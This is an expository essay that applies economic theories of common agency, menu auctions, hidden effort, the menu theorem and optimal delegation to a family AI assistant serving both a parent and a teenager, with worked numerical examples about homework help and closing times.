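People may not choose truthful schedules. Bernheim and Whinston give an example with two bidders and an object in two parts. The first bidder values the first part at 6, the second part at 5 and the whole at 8. The second bidder values them at 5, 6 and 7. The joint value is highest, at 12, when the first bidder gets the first part and the second bidder gets the second. But if both offer 7 for the whole and nothing for the parts, neither can gain by changing its offer alone. Because the rival offers nothing for a single part, a bidder who wanted just one would have to beat the rival's 7 for the whole, and neither part is worth more than 6 to either bidder. The first bidder therefore gets both parts, and the joint value is 8.

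In one equilibrium of the homework auction, the parent offers 7 for no help and nothing for the other options, while the child offers 7 for full answers and nothing for the rest. The assistant gives no help, the parent keeps 1 and the child keeps 0. To get guided help, either of them would have to pay at least 7 for it alone, and it isn't worth that much to either. The family keeps 1 out of a possible 10. This is fairly close to how families argue, with each side pushing for its favourite option and nobody arguing for the compromise.

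Bernheim and Whinston reply first that a principal's best responses always include a truthful schedule, whatever the others offer, so nobody loses by using one. Their second reply is that if the principals can talk to each other, even without making binding promises, only the payoffs from truthful equilibria are stable. Here, new offers would raise the parent's payoff from 1 to 3 and the child's from 0 to 2, and neither would then want to depart from those offers. The second reply seems stronger for a family than for lobbyists, because a parent and child who live together can talk every day.

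The experimental evidence is against truthful equilibria. In *Common Agency and Computational Complexity*, Kirchsteiger and Prat (1999) call an equilibrium "natural" if each principal offers money for at most one option. They had people play a game in which the natural and truthful equilibria led to different choices. The agent chose the natural equilibrium's option in 65% of matches and the truthful one's in fewer than 5%. Kirchsteiger and Prat also show that a natural equilibrium takes far less computation to find. We can't infer from one laboratory game what parents and teenagers would do, but a result this lopsided is a good reason not to expect truthful schedules from people who write their own.

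Software might help with the computation, for instance by asking each side to value every option and then working out the offers, but it would have to rely on what they told it. Truthful offers are also not always best for the people making them. *Reform for Sale* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2023) cites work showing that principals may all prefer another equilibrium when each cares about only part of what the agent does.

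### When a dollar costs the child more

So far we have assumed that a dollar is worth the same to the parent and the child. Dixit and colleagues drop that assumption. They let a principal's satisfaction $U_i(a, c_i)$ be any continuous function of the agent's action $a$ and the payment $c_i$, as long as it falls when the payment rises. A truthful schedule then offers, for each action, the payment that would leave the principal as satisfied as in equilibrium, except that the payment can't go below zero or above what the principal can pay.

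They prove that truthful equilibria remain Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible change of action and payments could make someone better off without making someone else worse off, counting the agent. But the action now depends on how the gains are divided. A person who has already paid a lot may be less willing to pay more, so one can no longer find the best action first and then work out the payments.

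In a simpler case, each dollar costs principal $i$ a fixed amount of satisfaction, $\kappa_i$. Bernheim and Whinston had already shown that principals who can reward the agent cheaply then count for more. With an agent that has no preferences of its own, the chosen action maximizes

$$\sum_i \frac{v_i(s)}{\kappa_i}.$$

Suppose giving up a dollar costs the parent 1 unit of satisfaction and costs the child, who lives on an allowance, 3 units. The child's values of 7, 4 and 0 are then worth only about 2.33, 1.33 and 0 in the auction. The weighted totals are 2.33 for full answers, 7.33 for guided help and 8 for no help. The assistant gives no help, the parent pays \$2.33 for it, and the child gets nothing, although neither has changed their mind about homework. The choice changes once a dollar costs the child more than twice what it costs the parent, as it surely does in most families.

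This outcome is still Pareto efficient, since moving to guided help would make the parent worse off. Outcomes can be efficient in this sense even if the richer side wins nearly every dispute. An auction between parent and child would give the parent much of the power that a precedence rule gives, but the parent would have to pay for it.

A hard limit on what the child can pay has a similar effect. If the child has only \$1 to spend on the essay, the parent can offer \$1.01 for no help. The child can't match this, and the parent keeps \$6.99 instead of \$3. *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models* (Boultzis, 2019) uses "deep pockets" for the assumption that principals can afford the payments truthful bidding requires. At home, the parent usually sets the child's allowance, and therefore how much the child can bid.

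Boultzis sets out two further assumptions of the standard model that fit a family assistant poorly. The first is that the agent likes being paid. He notes that offering an official more for a preferred policy makes no sense if the official dislikes contributions. Offering money to software that is indifferent to it makes no more sense. A developer could program the assistant to pick the option with the largest total offer, but then the developer's rule would determine the choice, whereas in the theory the agent's self-interest does.

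The second is that each principal cares only about its own payments. A parent may well mind if the child spends a month's savings on essay answers, particularly if the parent provided the savings. Boultzis shows that the outcome can still be efficient when people mind others' payments much less than their own. But a parent who ends up covering the child's payments minds them about as much as the parent's own, so relying on that result here would be risky.

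These objections are mostly about money, so using another scarce resource, such as a fixed number of points, might avoid several of them.

### Paying for effort that nobody sees

In the menu auction, the principals can see what the agent does and pay accordingly. Bernheim and Whinston's other 1986 paper, *Common Agency*, deals with an agent whose effort is hidden. A human tutor is a better example of this than software. The parent and the child can't see how carefully the tutor prepares, but they can see the mark on the essay, and each can promise a bonus that depends on it.

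Bernheim and Whinston reach one reassuring result and one discouraging one. Whatever level of effort the tutor settles on, the two bonuses together bring it about at the lowest possible cost. Otherwise either principal would gain by replacing the combination with a cheaper one. But it may be the wrong level of effort. Separate offers generally match what the principals would have achieved together only if the hidden effort would have cost them nothing had they cooperated. That is so in three cases:

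- the tutor already prefers the effort that suits the parent and child best
- the tutor doesn't care how much effort to make
- the tutor is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average payment matters and not how much it varies.

Outside these cases, a tutor who dislikes risk needs extra pay to accept a bonus that depends on an uncertain mark. If the parent and child both want a better mark, each is tempted to leave the cost of motivating the tutor to the other, because each weighs half the joint gain from more effort against the whole of the extra cost. Under fairly general conditions, the tutor works less than the parent and child would have wanted if they had set the bonus together.

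The principals could restore the joint result by paying a risk-neutral intermediary who alone pays the tutor. Bernheim and Whinston stress that this works only if they never deal with the agent directly. A parent who also promised the tutor a private bonus would undo the arrangement.

An assistant that is indifferent to what it does falls under the second case, so its hidden effort shouldn't be a problem. The company behind the assistant is a more plausible worry, because it pays for the computing power that long tutoring sessions use, and families can't see how much it decides to spend.

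Lefebvre and Martimort study hidden effort when the principals want opposite things. In their model, interest groups try to influence a policy-maker whose effort makes a reform more likely to pass, and payments can depend only on whether it passes. If payments can go in either direction, every equilibrium is truthful and efficient, and every group takes part. But the policy-maker would then have to pay groups that the result has hurt, and would probably refuse. If the policy-maker can't be made to pay, each group pays only when it gets the result it wants, and offers less than that result is worth to it. The equilibrium is no longer efficient, and the weaker side may stop bidding.

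Their model applies easily to the tutor. Let $e$ be the probability that the child writes the essay unaided, and let achieving that probability cost the tutor $5e^2$ in effort. The parent values an unaided essay at 8, and the child values an aided one at 5. Joint value is greatest at $e = 0.3$, which is the outcome when payments can go in both directions. When payments can't be negative, the parent offers 4 for an unaided essay, the child offers nothing, and $e$ rises to 0.4.

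The child has a good reason to offer nothing. When the parent offers 4, the child still gets their preferred result 60% of the time for free, which is worth $0.6 \times 5 = 3$. Promising the tutor \$1 for that result would raise its probability to 70%, but the child would have to pay every time it happened, including the many times it would have happened anyway. The child's expected gain would fall to $0.7 \times (5 - 1) = 2.80$. So the child offers nothing, and the tutor pushes for unaided work harder than the parent's and child's combined preferences would justify.

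The inefficiency arises when payments can't be negative and can depend only on results. The first restriction isn't enough by itself, since the original menu auction also rules out negative payments and its truthful equilibria are efficient. A family assistant can avoid the second restriction when parent and child bid over a setting that both can see, such as the closing time, but less easily when they care about how much of the essay the child really wrote.

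## Hidden information and why menus are enough

In the menu auction, the parent and child know each other's values and have nothing to learn from the agent. But often the agent knows something they don't. A tutor finds out within a week how far behind the child is, and may prefer to stay vague about it if more tutoring means more pay. Economists call this hidden knowledge the agent's type. A principal who wants to act on it needs a procedure for drawing it out, such as a questionnaire, a choice of packages or a long negotiation. Nobody could check every possible procedure, so economists look for a simple class of procedures that can achieve whatever the others can.

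### One principal can simply ask

The revelation principle provides such a class when there is a single principal. Suppose the parent alone hires the tutor and asks for a weekly progress rating from 1 to 10, with low ratings leading to more tutoring. The tutor does best by reporting 3 if the child is behind, which leads to four hours of tutoring a week, and 8 if the child is on track, which leads to two.

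Instead of using the scale, the parent could ask whether the child is behind and promise four hours if the tutor says yes and two if the tutor says no. The tutor has no new reason to lie. If the child is on track, saying yes would bring the same four hours as a rating of 3, and the tutor already chose to give an 8 instead in that case.

The general argument is just as short. Let $g(m)$ be the outcome after message $m$, let $V(o,t)$ be how much an agent of type $t$ likes outcome $o$, and let $m^*(t)$ be that agent's best message. The principal asks for the type and promises $\phi(t) = g(m^*(t))$. An agent of type $t$ could always have sent the message that suits another type $t'$, so

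$$V(\phi(t),t) \ge V(\phi(t'),t) \quad \text{for every } t'.$$

The tutor therefore does best by answering honestly, and the outcome is the same as before. The arrangement may still be expensive, because making honesty worthwhile for the tutor may require the parent to pay for hours the child doesn't need. But a parent looking for the best arrangement only has to consider direct questions that the tutor will answer truthfully.

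### Why asking fails with two principals

The tutor's preferences among the parent's offers may depend on what the child has offered, and asking the tutor its type doesn't reveal this. Pavan and Calzolari (2010) show what can go wrong in an example with two principals and an agent whose effort is hidden. Here the parent is the first principal, the child the second and the tutor the agent. Each principal can offer a weak, medium or strong bonus, and the tutor works hard only if at least one bonus is strong. The table gives the payoffs to the parent, the child and the tutor, in that order, once the tutor has chosen how hard to work.

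| | Child offers strong | Child offers medium | Child offers weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent offers strong | 4, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 3 |
| Parent offers medium | 5, 5, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 6, 1 |
| Parent offers weak | 6, 5, 2 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 6, 4 |

Everyone knows these numbers, so the tutor has no type to report, and a procedure that asks only for the type amounts to a single fixed bonus. If the parent and child each name one bonus without choosing at random, the only equilibrium is a strong bonus from the parent and a medium one from the child, with payoffs of 4, 5 and 5. A medium bonus from the parent and a strong one from the child would give everyone 5, but either the parent or the child could get 6 by switching to a weak bonus, so neither would stick to it.

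Now suppose the parent offers a menu of two bonuses, strong and medium, the child offers strong and weak, and the tutor picks one from each menu. Of the four combinations, the tutor prefers medium from the parent and strong from the child, so everyone gets 5.

This time neither the parent nor the child gains by changing menus. If the parent offers only a weak bonus, hoping for 6, the tutor takes the child's weak bonus as well, because that gives the tutor 4 instead of 2, and the parent gets 3. If the child offers only a weak bonus, the tutor takes the parent's strong one, and the child gets 4. No other menu gives either of them more than 5.

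Each principal evidently needs to respond to the tutor's dealings with the other. The parent could ask the tutor to report the child's procedure too, but that procedure may depend on what the tutor reports about the parent's, and so on endlessly. In 1999 Epstein and Peters built a language rich enough to handle this regress, but Pavan and Calzolari note that people haven't used it in applications because it is so complex.

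Pavan and Calzolari suggest that each principal ask the agent for its type and for the contracts it is choosing with the other principals. The parent would promise the tutor a medium bonus if the tutor takes the child's strong bonus, and a strong bonus otherwise, which has the same effect as the menu above. This method finds all the equilibria in which nobody randomizes and the agent's choice from one menu does not depend on the options it turned down in the others.

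### The menu theorem

Peters (2001) and Martimort and Stole (2002) had already shown that principals can do without reports. Whatever procedure a principal uses, each message the agent can send leads to some contract. The principal can instead offer the set of these contracts as a menu. The agent sees every principal's menu and picks the contracts it would otherwise have obtained through its messages.

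Under the menu theorem, any equilibrium outcome of a game with arbitrary procedures is also an equilibrium outcome of the game in which principals offer only menus. The converse holds if the wider game allows every menu.

A company could let parents express their wishes with sliders, a questionnaire or a long conversation with the assistant. If the parent can't revise the result afterwards, each method is equivalent to giving the assistant a list of options to choose from. The company could ask for this list directly without ruling out any equilibrium outcome, though parents might well find it easier to have a conversation than to list every combination of closing time and homework help.

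The theorem doesn't determine which menus people will offer, and it doesn't guarantee an efficient result or a single equilibrium. In the tutor example, the parent's single strong bonus and the child's single medium bonus are still an equilibrium when menus are allowed. This equilibrium gives the parent 4 instead of 5 and makes nobody better off, but a family could remain in it even with a well-designed menu screen.

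### Options that nobody takes

In the better equilibrium, the tutor never takes the parent's strong bonus or the child's weak one, but the equilibrium depends on both. If the child removed the weak bonus from the menu, the parent could offer only a weak one and get 6. If the parent removed the strong bonus, the child could do the same.

Feng calls such unused options "strategic shields" and explains them by building the other principal's menu into the agent's preferences. If the other principal offers the menu $M_j$, an agent of type $t$ values option $o_i$ from principal $i$ at

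$$v_i(o_i,t \mid M_j) = \max_{o_j \in M_j} V(o_i,o_j,t).$$

This is the most the agent can get by combining $o_i$ with something from the other menu. In the tutor example, the parent's weak bonus is worth 2 to the tutor if the child offers only a strong bonus. If the child also offers a weak one, the value rises to 4, because the tutor would then take both weak bonuses, which is bad for the parent.

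Once the rival's menu is built in, each principal faces an ordinary one-principal problem, and the revelation principle applies again. When principals care only about their own part of the outcome and the agent is never indifferent between two outcomes, solving these problems together finds every equilibrium with fixed menus except those that contain unused options. The equilibria it misses can be better for the principals: in one of Feng's examples, an equilibrium with an unused option gives the two principals payoffs of 4 and 2, while a simpler one gives them 3.5 and 2. Feng thinks the scope for such gains is limited, since an unused option can only make things harder for the rival.

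A child might keep "no homework with the assistant tonight" on the menu without meaning to use it, because the assistant would choose it if the parent cut the hours too far. If a designer hid options that nobody had picked for a month, the child would lose this protection, and the parent might then find it worthwhile to cut the hours.

### When a tie divides the family

If the agent is indifferent between two options, a single principal can usually assume it will pick the one the principal prefers. With two principals, its choice has to suit both. Feng gives an example where neither option does, and the numbers fit a family quite well.

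Suppose the parent controls the closing time and the child controls the kind of homework help. The assistant knows whether there is an exam the next day, and its designer programmed it to choose the combination from which the child should learn most. On the night before an exam, this is guided help until 11 p.m., which parent and child both want too. That night, the parent values closing at 11 p.m. at 10 and closing at 9 p.m. at 0, and the child values guided help at 10 and full answers at 0.

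On an ordinary night, the parent gets 5 if the assistant closes at 9 p.m. and nothing if it closes at 11 p.m. The child gets 5 from full answers and nothing from guided help. Two combinations tie for the most learning. One is guided help until 9 p.m., which suits only the parent. The other is full answers until 11 p.m., which gives the child time to study them but suits only the child.

Say that nine nights in ten are ordinary and that both offer both of their options, so that the assistant can adapt. If it breaks the tie in the parent's favour with probability $q$, the parent gets on average

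$$0.9 \times 5q + 0.1 \times 10 = 4.5q + 1.$$

If the parent offered only 9 p.m., they would get 5 on every ordinary night and nothing before exams, an average of 4.5. The parent therefore offers both times only if $q$ is at least 7/9. By the same reasoning, the child offers both kinds of help only if the assistant favours the child at least 7/9 of the time, and these two conditions can't both hold.

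An even split would work if at least one night in five came before an exam, but most 15-year-olds have fewer exams than that. Always favouring the parent in a tie wouldn't help either, because the child would then offer only full answers.

These numbers show only that the two flexible menus are not an equilibrium. If the parent offers just 9 p.m. and the child just full answers, each gets 4.5 on average and neither can do better by changing their own menu alone. But these menus leave the assistant no choice. On the night before an exam, it closes at nine and gives full answers, even though it knows about the exam and both parent and child would have wanted something else.

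Feng identifies several conditions under which ties cause no such trouble. One is that at most one principal offers more than one option. Another is that the agent's ranking of one principal's options never depends on what it gets from the others. A family assistant will often fail the second condition, because how late it should stay open depends on what kind of work the child is doing.

### When each principal screens separately

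In economics, a principal screens an agent by designing offers so that different types of agent choose differently. Principals who screen the same agent separately can also screen too much. *A complete characterization of equilibria in an intrinsic common agency screening game* (Martimort, Semenov and Stole, 2018) studies intrinsic common agency where the agent produces something at a hidden cost and each principal pays the agent according to the same visible output.

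Suppose the output is hours of tutoring per month. The tutor's cost per hour, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anything from \$10 to \$20, and only the tutor knows it. A tutor with low costs can pretend to have high ones, so the parent and child have to pay such a tutor more than the work costs. The excess is called an information rent. The parent and child can reduce it by ordering fewer hours from tutors who report high costs, which makes pretending less profitable.

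Let $S'(q)$ be what one more hour is worth to the principals together when they already have $q$ hours. Let $H(\theta) = F(\theta)/f(\theta)$, where $F$ is the probability that the tutor's cost is no higher than $\theta$ and $f$ is the corresponding density. If the principals know the cost and cooperate, they order hours until $S'(q) = \theta$. If the cost is hidden and they make one joint offer, they stop at

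$$S'(q) = \theta + H(\theta).$$

If $n$ principals make separate offers, then in the equilibrium with smooth payment schedules they stop at

$$S'(q) = \theta + nH(\theta).$$

Here $H(\theta) = \theta - 10$. If one more hour is worth $50 - 5q$ dollars to the parent and child together, the tutor works the following number of hours.

| Tutor's hourly cost | Cost known | Cost hidden, joint offer | Cost hidden, separate offers |
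|---|---|---|---|
| \$10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| \$15 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| \$20 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The $n$ comes from adding up what the principals separately try to maximize. If $T(q)$ is the total payment and $U$ is the tutor's rent, the sum is

$$S(q) - \theta q - nU + (n-1)\bigl(T(q) - \theta q\bigr).$$

The rent counts $n$ times because each principal hopes to keep all of any reduction in it and ignores the others' loss from fewer hours. Martimort and colleagues compare this to a tragedy of the commons. The last term is a multiple of the tutor's payoff. The tutor is already maximizing that payoff, so the term has no effect at the margin when schedules are smooth.

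If the schedules have jumps, that last term matters and there are many other equilibria. The principals can often do better in one of these by refusing to pay for fewer than a minimum number of hours, which limits how far any of them can cut.

All of this depends on the agent profiting from its private information. Software doesn't need to be paid, so it earns no rent that a parent and child could reduce by giving it separate instructions. The company behind it has private information about its computing costs, but the distortion would arise only if the parent and child paid the company separately for the same service, and in most families at most one person pays.

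### Keeping the last word

The menu theorem also assumes that principals are bound by their menus. *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (Han and Xiong, 2023) allows principals to keep some discretion. The agent's message narrows what a principal may do, and the principal makes the final choice.

One of their examples can be retold as a dispute over hours. The parent chooses the closing time, and the child chooses whether to get guided homework help from the assistant or not use it for homework at all. The table lists the parent's payoff first, then the child's. The assistant's payoff equals the parent's, as it might if its designer had put the parent's goals first.

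| | Child uses guided help | Child doesn't use the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant closes at 9 p.m. | 8, −8 | 0, 0 |
| Assistant closes at 11 p.m. | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the parent and child both offer binding menus. If the child's menu includes guided help, the parent offers only 9 p.m. and the assistant chooses guided help, which gives the parent 8 and the child −8. A child who foresees this offers only "don't use the assistant", so everyone gets 0.

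Now suppose the child waits to see the parent's rule before deciding. If the parent chooses 9 p.m., the child won't use the assistant and the parent gets 0. If the parent chooses 11 p.m., the child uses guided help and both get 1. The parent therefore commits to 11 p.m. No pair of binding menus has this outcome as an equilibrium, so the menu theorem fails here. The child gains by not letting the assistant decide, but the arrangement works only if the parent is bound by the later closing time.

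Han and Xiong show that discretion makes no new outcomes possible when each principal sees only its own contract and its own messages from the agent. In another of their examples, both principals want to match their actions to a fact that only the agent knows, but the agent wants them to act on different versions of it. With private messages, the agent can tell each of them something different. If the offers and messages are public and the principals keep some discretion, they can notice the mismatch and choose actions that leave the agent with nothing to gain. This is an argument for showing parent and child the same message about shared matters such as tonight's closing time, but not for showing the parent the child's private conversations.

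Han and Xiong extend their analysis to principals who can't fully bind themselves, and they treat discretion as a special case of this imperfect commitment. Parents are usually in this position. A parent might offer "9 p.m., or 11 p.m. if the essay draft is done", wait for the draft, and then close the assistant at nine anyway, as ChatGPT's quiet hours allow. A child who expects this has little reason to finish the draft early. The parent's offer would count as a menu in the theorem's sense only if the product kept the parent from withdrawing it, at least for that evening.

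### An agent with no stake of its own

A family assistant's private information is mostly what each person has told it. The child mentions an exam, and the parent mentions that the child has been sleeping badly. A tutor may distort such facts to get more paid hours. The assistant gains nothing by distorting them unless its designer has given it an objective that rewards doing so, so the parent doesn't have to reward it for honesty. It may still make mistakes that better incentives won't correct.

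The child does have a stake, because if an exam means two more hours, the child has a reason to claim one even when there isn't one. The assistant will then pass on the false report in good faith. The incentive problem has moved from the agent to the people who inform it, so a designer who wants truthful reports has to make honesty worthwhile for both parent and child.

The menu theorem still holds after this change, but it implies little when the assistant is indifferent. Such an assistant finds every choice from the menus equally good, so every night is a tie and the tie-breaking rule determines every outcome. The theory becomes more informative once the designer gives the assistant an objective, such as maximizing learning or minimizing total disappointment. The results about unused options and divided ties then apply as they would to a human agent, with the designer's objective in place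 of the agent's tastes.

Software can also behave in ways that economists usually ignore. Pavan and Calzolari find it implausible that a buyer's purchase from one seller would depend on which of another seller's offers the buyer had turned down. But they also give an example with three principals in which an indifferent agent's reaction depends on which principal changed a menu, which sustains an outcome that would otherwise not be an equilibrium. A designer could easily program an assistant to do the same, for instance by having it favour whichever family member had offered more options.

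Such a rule can influence bargaining only if the parent and child know about it, because they have to predict what the assistant will choose before they can tell which menus are worth offering. They can do this with a published rule. It is much harder if a language model makes the choice and, like the models that Laddha and colleagues tested, may favour an instruction because of where it appears in the text.

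## Limits set by the parent, choices left to the child

A parent can limit what the child may do with the assistant and let the child choose within those limits. Limits are useful here because parents can't pay an assistant, and most don't want to pay a child for each well-behaved evening. A precedence rule can enforce the limits, but it doesn't determine how narrow they should be.

Economists study this as the problem of delegation, and they usually trace it to Bengt Holmström's work of the late 1970s, published in 1984 as *On The Theory of Delegation*. A principal faces a better-informed party with somewhat different wishes and can't use payments. The principal chooses a delegation set, meaning the range of choices left open, and the informed party picks from it. For now the parent is the only principal and the child is the informed party, while the assistant simply provides what the child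 chooses. In the form that *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives it, the parent's problem is

$$\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_P(a_D(t),\,t)\bigr],$$

where $t$ is what only the child knows, $a_D(t)$ is the child's favourite option in the set $D$, and $u_P$ is the parent's payoff, averaged over everything $t$ might be.

A wide set of permitted choices makes use of what the child knows but also lets the child act on wishes the parent doesn't share. Armstrong (1995) describes the same tension in *Delegation and Discretion*, where limits that restrain an untrustworthy agent also restrict a trustworthy one.

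### How much homework help to allow

Suppose the right amount of help with an assignment, $t$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most that any of the child's assignments calls for. Only the child knows $t$, and the child always wants $t + 0.2$. If the child gets an amount $a$, the parent's loss is $(a-t)^2$, so one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to it.

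With no limit, the child always takes $t + 0.2$ and the parent loses $0.2^2 = 0.040$. If the parent fixes help at 0.5, the child can't deliberately take too much, but the amount is often wrong, and the parent's average loss is $1/12$, or about 0.083. If these were the only two options, the parent should let the child choose the amount.

A cap is better than either. Let $b$ be the child's bias, meaning how much more than $t$ the child wants, and let $c$ be the cap. The child takes $t + b$ if the cap allows it and $c$ if it doesn't. A small change in the cap matters only when the cap binds, which happens when $t$ is above $c - b$. The child then gets $c$ while the parent would like $t$, so the best cap equals the average of $t$ over those nights. That average is halfway between $c - b$ and 1, so

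$$c = \frac{(c-b)+1}{2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c = 1-b.$$

Writing out the parent's expected loss leads to the same answer:

$$L(c) = b^2(c-b) + \int_{c-b}^{1}(c-t)^2\,dt = b^2(c-b) + \frac{(1-c)^3+b^3}{3}.$$

The slope of the parent's expected loss with respect to the cap $c$ is $b^2 - (1-c)^2$, so the loss is lowest at $c = 1-b$. With a bias of 0.2, the best cap is 0.8 and the parent's expected loss is about 0.029. The child also does much better under this cap than with a fixed level of 0.5. If the child's loss is the squared distance from $t + 0.2$, it averages 0.021 under the cap and 0.123 under the fixed level.

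The same numbers apply to the dispute over hours. If the child's work could require the assistant until any time between 8 and 11 p.m., and the child always wants 36 minutes more than the work requires, the best closing time is 10:24 p.m.

As the two sides' wishes converge, the cap loosens.

| Child's bias | Best cap | Nights when it binds | Parent's loss with the cap | Parent's loss with no cap |
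|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 40% | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.075 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.083 | 0.250 |

The cap sometimes rules out help that parent and child both want. With a bias of 0.2, this happens on one night in five, when the right amount of help is above 0.8. The parent can't make an exception for those nights, because the child would claim it on other nights too.

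Once the bias reaches 0.5, the child always takes the maximum, so the cap has the same effect as a fixed level. Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, finds that this changes when the principal limits two decisions together. Even with a bias of 2/3 in each of two subjects, a parent can gain by fixing the total amount of help and letting the child divide it between them. Because the child can't increase the total, they have reason to use the help where they need it more.

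### When a simple cap falls short

When $t$ is spread evenly, no other delegation set does better than the cap, but this result depends on the distribution. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) shows this with a two-point example, adapted here to a bias of 0.2. Half of the child's assignments are easy and call for 0.3, and the other half are hard and call for 0.8. The parent allows only those two amounts. On an easy night the child would like 0.5, which is closer to 0.3 than to 0.8, so the child takes 0.3. On a hard night the child takes 0.8. The parent gets the right amount every time, whereas under the best cap, 0.8, the child would take 0.5 on easy nights and the parent's average loss would be 0.02.

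So a few well-separated options can sometimes do what a sliding scale can't. For other distributions and preferences, the best set may be a single option, one interval, or two intervals. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) gives conditions for each.

A parent may have no idea how often hard assignments come up. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) look for the rule with the smallest loss on the worst possible night. Without lotteries, the best rule is full discretion if the bias is at most 0.5 and a fixed level otherwise. With a bias of 0.2, full discretion and the cap of 0.8 both have a worst-night loss of 0.040, so a parent who sets that cap because of a mistaken guess about how often hard assignments come up loses nothing by this standard.

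Random limits can do better than fixed ones. Under the best rule that He and colleagues find, the child can always choose a low default, can never choose amounts just above it, and may be able to choose from a range of higher amounts whose limits vary at random. For a bias of 0.5, this lowers the worst-night loss from 0.25 to about 0.17. For a bias of 0.2, the loss falls only from 0.040 to 0.039, which seems too small a gain to justify telling a 15-year-old that tonight's limit was set at random.

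A more serious worry is that the child may not know $t$. Many students ask for an answer before finding out whether they could work it out themselves. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Giving an agent more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control. The shape of the delegation set may also matter. He and colleagues point to earlier work in which removing the middle options gives an agent a stronger reason to become informed. A child who can choose only between one hint and a full worked example has more reason to try the problem first.

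The child may also go elsewhere. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) the informed party can turn down everything on offer and keep the status quo, and *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) covers alternatives whose value depends on what that party knows. In the homework example, suppose another chatbot will give any amount of help, but using it lowers the child's payoff by 0.09, in the same units as the squared distances. The child then switches to it whenever the cap would hold them more than 0.3 below the amount of help they want. With a cap of 0.8 that happens when $t$ is above 0.9, and the parent's expected loss rises from 0.029 to 0.031.

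The parent's expected loss is 0.031 for every cap from 0.2 to 0.9. Lowering the cap only shifts the range of nights it affects, because on harder nights the child leaves the assistant. The parent might as well choose 0.9, since the child then never has a reason to leave and the family keeps whatever protections come with the assistant.

### Two principals and a few regimes

Feng takes delegation to the case of two principals. Each controls one part of the outcome, $o_1$ or $o_2$, and offers a menu of values for it. The menu theorem makes it enough to consider menus. The agent alone knows its type $t$, picks one value from each menu, and wants the two parts to add up to $t$:

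$$V = -(t - o_1 - o_2)^2.$$

Each principal $i$ has an ideal value for its own part, $o_i^*(t)$, which may depend on $t$, and cares about it with weight $r_i(t)$:

$$u_i = -r_i(t)\,\bigl(o_i - o_i^*(t)\bigr)^2.$$

Neither principal minds what the other's part turns out to be. There are no payments, and the agent can't opt out.

In a family version, the assistant is the agent, the parent is principal 1, and the child is principal 2. The assistant knows how much total help an assignment needs, and its designer has told it to provide that amount. The parent's menu sets a base level of help, and the child's menu sets how much the assistant may add.

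Feng's simplest result applies when the two ideals always add up to $t$, so the parent and child have little to disagree about. Each principal can then offer exactly the values it would ever want, and each always gets its ideal, which Feng calls "no compromise". Suppose the parent wants 60% of the needed help to be practice exercises and the child wants the other 40% to be explanations. On a night with $t = 0.5$, the assistant provides 0.3 of exercises and 0.2 of explanations. It could also reach 0.5 with other combinations from the two menus, but it loses nothing by choosing the one both prefer.

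The more interesting equilibrium has one principal offering a few fixed values, or regimes, while the other gives the agent full discretion within each regime. It requires principal 1's ideal to be constant over each of several ranges of $t$. Call that constant $o_1^x$ in range $x$. Principal 2's menu must also be able to supply whatever is left over, $t - o_1^x$. The remaining conditions limit how far principal 2's wishes can differ from the agent's. Let $F$ be the distribution of $t$, $f$ its density and $\kappa$ half the smallest value of $r_2$, and define

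$$G(t) = \kappa F(t) + 2r_2(t)\bigl(t - o_1^x - o_2^*(t)\bigr)f(t).$$

Leaving aside a technical continuity requirement, Feng proves that the regimes and the discretion form an equilibrium if

- $G$ never falls as $t$ rises, either within a range or at the cutoff between two ranges
- at the lowest $t$, the two principals' ideals add up to exactly $t$
- at the highest $t$, they add up to at least $t$.

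If $t$ is spread evenly and principal 2's weight is constant, the condition on $G$ means that principal 2's ideal can rise at most 1.25 times as fast as $t$ within a range, and that the two ideals together must not jump upwards at a cutoff.

Here is a family that meets all of these conditions. The parent wants a base level of 0 when the assignment needs less than 0.5 and 0.5 when it needs more. The child wants the assistant to add 20% more than the amount still missing.

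| Help needed | Parent's regime | Assistant adds | Child's ideal addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.48 |

The parent offers the two base levels, the child offers any addition from 0 to 0.5, and the total is always right. The child gets a little less than they wanted but can't do better with a different menu. Leaving gaps in the menu wouldn't help, because the assistant would round down about as often as it rounded up.

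### Does a family fit the model?

Feng's examples come from business and government. A franchisor chooses among a few store formats, and its franchisees set prices and products within each format. A telephone carrier offers service tiers, and a manufacturer tailors handsets to them. A federal authority sets compliance regimes, while state agencies make the finer adjustments. Feng doesn't discuss families, so applying the model to them is an inference.

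Part of this arrangement is attractive because many parents probably think about homework in a few broad modes, such as an ordinary night, a deadline and exam week, and have no firm views on the details within each. The child is the one who notices whether a second example would help. Setting limits for three modes also takes the parent far less time than setting a rule for every assignment.

In Feng's equilibrium, however, both menus are fixed in advance, and the agent, here the assistant, chooses the regime as well as the fine adjustment. The child contributes by leaving the menu wide. The model therefore doesn't quite describe a family in which the parent picks tonight's regime and the teenager chooses freely within it.

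The child could have the discretion if the child were the agent, but someone else would then have to be the second principal. For example, a school might allow a few modes of AI use for each kind of assignment while the parent leaves the rest to the child. That fits Feng's roles better, provided the child wants the right total. But the dispute is then between parent and school, and the child's wishes count only through the child's choices.

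Feng's agent also knows $t$, but a family assistant has to rely largely on what the child says about the assignment, and the child may exaggerate.

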